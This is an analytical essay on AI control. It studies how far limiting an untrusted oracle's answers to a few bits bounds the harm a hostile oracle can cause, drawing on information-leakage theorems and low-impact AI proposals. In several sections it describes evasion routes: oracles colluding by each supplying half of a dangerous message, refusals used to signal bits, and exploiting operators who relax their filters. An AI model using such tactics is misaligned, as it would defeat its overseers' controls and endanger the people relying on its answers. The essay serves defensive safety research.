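If officials ask an oracle whether to evacuate the coast and always follow its answer, limiting the answer to one bit guarantees that a hostile oracle causes, on average, at most twice as much harm as a coin tossed in its place. This does not make the answer safe, because the protection depends on how much harm the coin would do.

### At most twice as bad as a coin

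Let H₀ and H₁ be the harm that follows from answering 0 and from answering 1, and suppose that neither is ever negative. A hostile oracle that knows everything picks the larger one, and

max(H₀, H₁) ≤ H₀ + H₁ = 2 × (H₀ + H₁)/2.

The last fraction is the average harm from a fair coin. The inequality holds in every possible state of the world, so it also holds on average over them.

The proof does not depend on how intelligent the oracle is, what its goals are or how the harm comes about. If answers chosen by coin flip would lead to a catastrophe one time in a million, a hostile oracle can raise the risk to at most two in a million. But if the risk with a coin is 30%, the limit is 60%, which is too high to be useful protection. In the choice between two databases, the oracle reaches the limit exactly, because it doubles the coin's 50% risk to 100%.

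The campsite manager's losses come close to the limit. If an unevacuated flood costs $50,000, a manager who follows a coin flip loses $3,500 on average (0.1 × 26 + 0.9 × 1 = 3.5, in thousands of dollars). A manager who follows the inverted forecast loses $6,800, just under twice as much. If the flood costs $5 million, the average losses are $251,000 with the coin and $501,800 with the inverted forecast. The ratio is still just under two, but the hostile forecaster now adds $250,800 to the average loss from following the coin, instead of $3,300.

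The comparison is with a coin that the manager trusts, not with having no forecast. Without a forecast, the manager evacuates and loses 2, so the inverted forecast is more than three times as bad as none in the first case and about 250 times as bad in the second. Before asking an untrusted oracle a question, its operators can therefore consider whether they would act on a coin flip's answer to it.

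With *k* bits there are 2ᵏ possible messages. The harm from the worst message is still no more than the sum of the harms from all of them, so it is at most 2ᵏ times the average harm from a message picked at random.

| Risk from a random message | Limit with 1 bit | Limit with 10 bits | Limit with 20 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 2 in a billion | about 1 in a million | about 1 in 1,000 |
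| 1 in a million | 2 in a million | about 1 in 1,000 | none |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 in 1,000 | none | none |
| 30% | 60% | none | none |

If a random message is harmful with probability *q*, the guarantee gives no protection once messages reach log₂(1/*q*) bits, which is about 20 bits for a one-in-a-million risk. A message of 100 characters takes about 800 bits, so the guarantee would help only if random strings of that length did harm less than once in 2⁸⁰⁰ tries. Harm may be that rare, since nearly all such strings are gibberish, but nobody can measure so small a probability. Armstrong and O'Rourke leave designers with a similar problem when they ask them to estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message.

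### The miracle theorem

Researchers who study leaks of secret data have proved a closely related result. *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2012) considers an attacker who sees a program's output and then guesses a secret. A gain function sets the value to the attacker of each guess for each possible secret. It can reward a guess that is close to the secret, gets part of it right, or succeeds within several tries.

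Later papers call their result the miracle theorem. If a program without randomness has *n* possible outputs, seeing the output multiplies the attacker's expected gain by at most *n*. This holds for every non-negative gain function, whatever the attacker believed beforehand.

The proof resembles the one for the coin. For each output, the attacker has a best guess. Making that guess every time would earn at most the original gain, which is the most the attacker could expect before seeing any output. The attacker makes it only when that output appears, so each output contributes at most the original gain. Adding up the *n* outputs gives at most *n* times the original gain.

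The attacker in the theorem receives the message, while a hostile oracle sends it. The same arithmetic applies because in both cases one side's knowledge can affect the other's actions only through one of *n* messages. The theorem compares the result with the most harmful fixed answer, so the coin gives a tighter limit. At the campsite, a forecaster who says "no flood" every night causes the manager a loss of 5, so the theorem's limit is twice that, or 10, while the coin's limit is 7.

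These limits also cover unforeseen effects. *Compositional security and collateral leakage* (Bordenabe, McIver and colleagues, 2016) describes a user whose password is one of three letters, each equally likely. A program makes him change it to a different letter, and an onlooker then learns one letter that the new password is not. If the user kept the old password for Twitter, the onlooker's chance of guessing it rises from a third to a half, although the program has nothing to do with Twitter. The paper shows how to limit such leaks without knowing which other secrets are at risk. Similarly, the factor of two applies to an oracle even if its operators can't list all the ways an answer could do harm. But they need to know how much harm a coin would do in all those ways together, which is much harder to find out.

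The limit requires that gains are never negative, a condition that *An Extension of the Adversarial Threat Model in Quantitative Information Flow* (Zarrabian and Sadeghi, 2024) includes when it restates the theorem. Suppose one answer wins a bet of $1 million and the other loses it. Choosing by coin flip breaks even on average, so the limit would be twice zero, which is zero, but a hostile oracle loses $1 million every time. The limit works again if we measure how far each outcome falls short of the best one. The coin then falls short by $1 million on average, so the limit is $2 million. That is the whole gap between winning and losing, so the guarantee, though true, rules out no outcome of an even bet.

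### Ratios and differences

Two years later, Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, in *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities*, gave an example of why a ratio alone can be a poor measure of a leak's severity. Each of 1,000 users has a random ten-bit password, and a program publishes the password of one user picked at random. For an attacker who wants to guess all the passwords, the chance of success rises from 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ to 2⁻⁹⁹⁹⁰. For an attacker who wants any one password, it rises from 1 in 1,024 to certainty. Both chances grow 1,024-fold, but the first attacker's is still negligible.

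They suggest, as a rough rule, that a leak is significant only if both the ratio and the difference are large. By this rule, a rise in probability from 0.000001 to 0.300001 is a far more significant leak than a rise from 0.4 to 0.7. The rule is a sensible way to judge how much a program has leaked. But if the probability is of a disaster, the people it would affect face 30 percentage points more risk in either case.

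Multiplying every gain by 1,000 also multiplies the difference by 1,000 but leaves the ratio unchanged. To get a finite limit on the difference for all gain functions at once, Alvim and colleagues have to fix in advance how widely the gains from one guess can vary. For an oracle, that spread is how much is at stake in the decision, and you can't determine it by counting the oracle's possible messages.

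The limit on the ratio is also easier to calculate, because it takes a single sum over the program's outputs. Alvim and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether a program can raise the chance of guessing a secret by more than a given number of percentage points, for the worst possible prior beliefs. There is therefore probably no fast general method for deciding this.

### Messages that carry less than one bit

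Sometimes a message carries only a fraction of a bit about what the sender knows, because the sender knows little or because the operators add noise. Let *I* be the mutual information between the message and the sender's knowledge, measured in nats (1 bit is about 0.693 nats), and let *R* be the range between the best and worst payoffs. Compared with a message that is unrelated to the sender's knowledge but equally likely to be 0 or 1, the message can shift the expected payoff by at most

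*R* × √(*I*/2).

This follows from Pinsker's inequality, a standard result. Breaking the link between the message and the sender's knowledge changes the probability of any event by at most √(*I*/2), so the average of any quantity can change by at most that fraction of the quantity's range.

One full bit can therefore shift the expected payoff by at most 59% of the range, and a hundredth of a bit by at most 6%. The first limit is slightly too high, since the true maximum for a yes-or-no answer is 50%. The second is almost exact. If the operators reverse the oracle's answer at random 44% of the time, the answer they read carries about a hundredth of a bit, and the oracle can still shift the expected payoff by 6% of the range.

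Because of the square root, cutting the information by a factor of 100 cuts the oracle's influence by only a factor of 10. The noise also weakens a helpful oracle as much as a hostile one.

The factor-of-two limit usually gives better protection against rare disasters. If answers chosen by coin flip would lead to a catastrophe one time in a million, this limit keeps the risk to at most two in a million, while the limit for a hundredth of a bit would allow the risk to rise by six percentage points.

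### When short answers add up

Suppose the operators ask 20 yes-or-no questions, each with a one-in-a-million risk if a coin toss decides the answer. If the consequences of each answer are separate, the limits add up, and a hostile oracle can raise the total risk to at most 40 in a million. If the harm depends on the combination of answers, the oracle can do far more, even if only one of the 2²⁰ (about a million) possible sequences is dangerous. Twenty coin tosses would produce that sequence about one time in a million, but an oracle that plans ahead could produce it every time.

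Two answers can be dangerous together even if each is safe alone. Suppose a town has two gates on its river, and opening the upper gate or closing the lower one is harmless, but doing both floods the streets. If the mayor flipped a coin for each gate, the town would flood one time in four. If the mayor instead asked a different oracle about each gate and both oracles were hostile, it would flood every time.

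Armstrong and O'Rourke consider designers who trust messages of up to five bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers. The designers could ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. This is safe if they can check the first half of the answer, reward the first oracle and shut it down before starting the second. But if they can check only the complete answer, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous ten-bit message and both can gain from the result. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions that break down into parts the designers can check one at a time.

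Extra messages can also arise without anyone planning them. *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow* (Kawamoto, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi, 2016) studies Crowds, a system that hides who sent a message by passing it between users. On a mobile network, users move and routes break, so the sender has to run the protocol again, and each run leaks more about who the sender is. Similarly, people who rephrase a question whenever they dislike the answer let an oracle send extra messages.

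How fast the total grows depends on the system's rules. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (Mestel, 2019) proves that for a system with fixed rules and finitely many internal states, the possible leak grows either in proportion to time or only with the logarithm of time, and gives a fast method for telling which. A system that answers yes or no every day can send 365 bits in a year, while the armed trigger, with its 366 options, can send at most about 8.5 bits.

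Mestel regards logarithmic growth as safe and growth in proportion to time as dangerous. This makes sense for secrets, because 8.5 bits reveal little of a long password. It is less reassuring if the signal opens a sluice, because a hostile sender needs only one signal to cause harm, and the limit on that harm is 366 times the average over all the possible messages.

### Silence as a message

An oracle that can answer "yes" or "no" or refuse to answer can send three messages, so the factor of two becomes a factor of three. A participant in the discussion of Simon Fischer's *How to safely use an optimizer* made this point about the case where two answers pass Fischer's filter. Even an oracle with only one acceptable answer can give it or withhold it, so its pattern of refusals over 1,000 questions could carry 1,000 bits.

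Refusals are most dangerous when the operators respond by relaxing the filter, as Fischer warned. In the earlier example, with 1,000 dangerous answers and a billion possible numbers, the chance that any dangerous answer passes is at most one in a million. If the operators cut the number of possible numbers to a tenth after each refusal, then after six refusals each dangerous answer has a one-in-1,000 chance of passing, and the chance that at least one passes is about 63%.

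Fischer suggests asking several different oracles and comparing the results, which may expose an oracle that withholds an answer if another one finds it. He adds that this fails if all sufficiently capable oracles arrive at the same deceptive strategy.

Silence can do harm even when the AI is honest and wants to help. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker et al., 2026) describes a defender who is equally likely to be strong or weak, and an attacker who does not know which. Without an AI, the attacker's best choice is a minor attack, which gives the defender a payoff of 2. The example then adds an AI that knows the defender's strength and can publish proof of it. If the defender is strong, the AI publishes the proof, the attacker stays away, and the payoff is 3. If the defender is weak, the AI stays silent. The attacker knows the AI would have published proof of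 strength, so he infers that the defender is weak and launches a major attack, and the payoff is −10. On average the defender gets −3.5 instead of 2.

The defender would be better off if the AI could commit in advance to saying nothing. Without such a commitment, nobody would believe that the AI would stay silent, because it would have an incentive to speak whenever the defender was strong. The factor-of-two guarantee does not rule out this kind of harm, because it assumes that readers' responses to each message are fixed, and here the AI's presence changes how the attacker responds.

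Operators can remove silence as a separate message by treating a missing answer as "no" at a fixed time, as Christiano's filter does. But they can then no longer distinguish a "no" from a breakdown.

### What a proof has to assume

A machine-checked proof can establish that a program has at most *n* possible messages. A conclusion about harm also requires a premise about what people and machines do when they receive those messages. If a random message does an expected harm of at most *h*, the system does at most *nh*. Without a figure for *h*, the proof gives no limit on harm.

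*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a framework that can include this premise. The framework combines a specification of which effects are acceptable, a mathematical model of how the AI's outputs affect the world, and a verifier that proves the AI meets the specification according to the model. For an oracle, the model is the hardest part because it has to describe how readers will respond, whereas counting a program's outputs is comparatively easy. Even a valid proof can be misleading if it relies on a wrong model of the readers.

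Metere's checker for AI agents allows eleven possible results per request, counting refusal. Suppose one of them is a request that deletes the customer database. A random choice would delete it one time in eleven. The limit guarantees only that an agent can make the deletion at most eleven times as likely as that, which still allows it to be certain, so the limit alone doesn't protect the database. Taking that request off the list would protect it, but only someone who knows what the request does would know to remove it.

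The premise also has to cover everyone who reads the answer. In another example from Mattsson and colleagues, a treasure lies in one of two places, and two rivals each choose one place to search. If both choose correctly, they share it. With no information, each expects half the treasure. If one rival reads a single bit that reveals the place, that rival's expected share rises to three quarters, because the other still guesses correctly half the time. If both read the bit, each expects half again.

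Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, tried to limit an AI's effects instead of its messages, using the kind of penalty that Armstrong had proposed in 2012. Their AI maximizes

*U* = *u* − *μR*,

where *u* measures success at its task, *R* is the penalty and *μ* sets its weight. In one version, *R* compares the worlds with and without the AI on millions or billions of details, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. Unpredictable effects like the sneeze's should not count. If the AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter who then swings a close election, the penalty should stay low.

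A useful answer is supposed to change something, however. Even the news that the AI had done anything might affect economic policy, so a strict penalty for affecting the world could keep it from answering at all. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore exclude the message's effects from the penalty. They add a second system that would send a random message if the AI were off, and compare worlds in which the same message went out. This gives the AI a reason not to influence the world in other ways, but they warn that the message itself can still be very dangerous.

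A more cautious version limits the AI to results that could have happened by luck. For example, the AI recommends one of 1,000 stocks, and its owners make an announcement afterwards only if that stock did better than all the others. A random pick would succeed one time in 1,000. The penalty compares only worlds in which the owners make this announcement, so the AI can make success almost certain but has to leave the rest of the world much as a lucky random pick would have left it. Choosing among 1,000 messages can raise the probability of success at most a thousandfold over a random choice.

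Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that several low-impact AIs could have a large impact together, and they describe a case where this is desirable. To aim a laser that must deflect an asteroid, one AI calculates the horizontal coordinate and another the vertical one, each acting as if the other were switched off. Each predicts that the laser will miss regardless of its own answer, so neither incurs a large penalty, and together they save the Earth. Two hostile answers could combine in the same way.

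### Lowering the stakes

Operators who cannot trust the sender can reduce how much depends on the answer. Suppose a hospital network asks an oracle whether to install a software update on its infusion pumps and follows the answer. One update in ten is faulty. Installing a faulty update on every pump costs $10 million, and rejecting a good one costs $1 million.

The network can add a safeguard that applies whenever the oracle says "yes":

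- It can make the step reversible by trying the update on 5% of the pumps first. A faulty update then costs $500,000 before the network removes it, and a good one arrives late, at a cost of $100,000.
- It can ask an independent reviewer, who judges nine in ten updates correctly whether they are good or faulty, and install only what both approve.
- It can wait six months to see what happens at other hospitals. This reveals every fault but loses half the benefit of a good update.

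The figures below are average costs per update, in thousands of dollars. In the last column, the network has no oracle and applies the safeguard to every update. Without an oracle or a safeguard, its best policy is to reject every update.

| Safeguard | Oracle always right | Oracle always wrong | No oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1,900 | 900 |
| Trial on 5% of pumps | 90 | 950 | 140 |
| Independent reviewer | 90 | 1,000 | 190 |
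| Six-month wait | 450 | 900 | 450 |

Without a safeguard, a false "yes" accounts for 1,000 of the 1,900 lost to the hostile oracle. The trial reduces this to 50, the reviewer to 100, and the wait to zero. The other 900 comes from good updates that the oracle rejects, and the safeguards don't reduce it because they apply only after a "yes". The network could avoid that loss by also testing the updates that the oracle rejects, but then the oracle's answer would no longer affect what the network does.

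The safeguards also make an honest oracle less useful. Without them, an oracle that is always right saves the network $900,000 per update. That saving falls to $50,000 with the trial, $100,000 with the reviewer, and zero with the wait. Each safeguard reduces the loss from a wrong answer by finding out the truth in another way, so the network has less reason to consult the oracle.

Each of these safeguards can fail. A hostile oracle could approve an update whose fault appears only after the trial ends. Waiting works only if other hospitals go first, and it doesn't help if a flaw in the old software is already harming patients. A reviewer who is a copy of the oracle may make the same choices, which would bring the figure back to 1,900.

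Another option is to ask only questions for which either answer is tolerable. The network's engineers could approve two updates themselves and ask the oracle which one to install. But then the oracle cannot warn them about a fault in both, which may be what they most need to know.

Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest a similar arrangement for choosing among research projects, where success is hard to judge without a comparison. The funder supports the project the oracle recommends and another picked at random from the same list, then rewards the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. If every project on the list is harmless, a bad recommendation wastes at most one grant. The random project gives the funder a baseline for judging the oracle, but the funder has to pay for two projects to get one recommendation.
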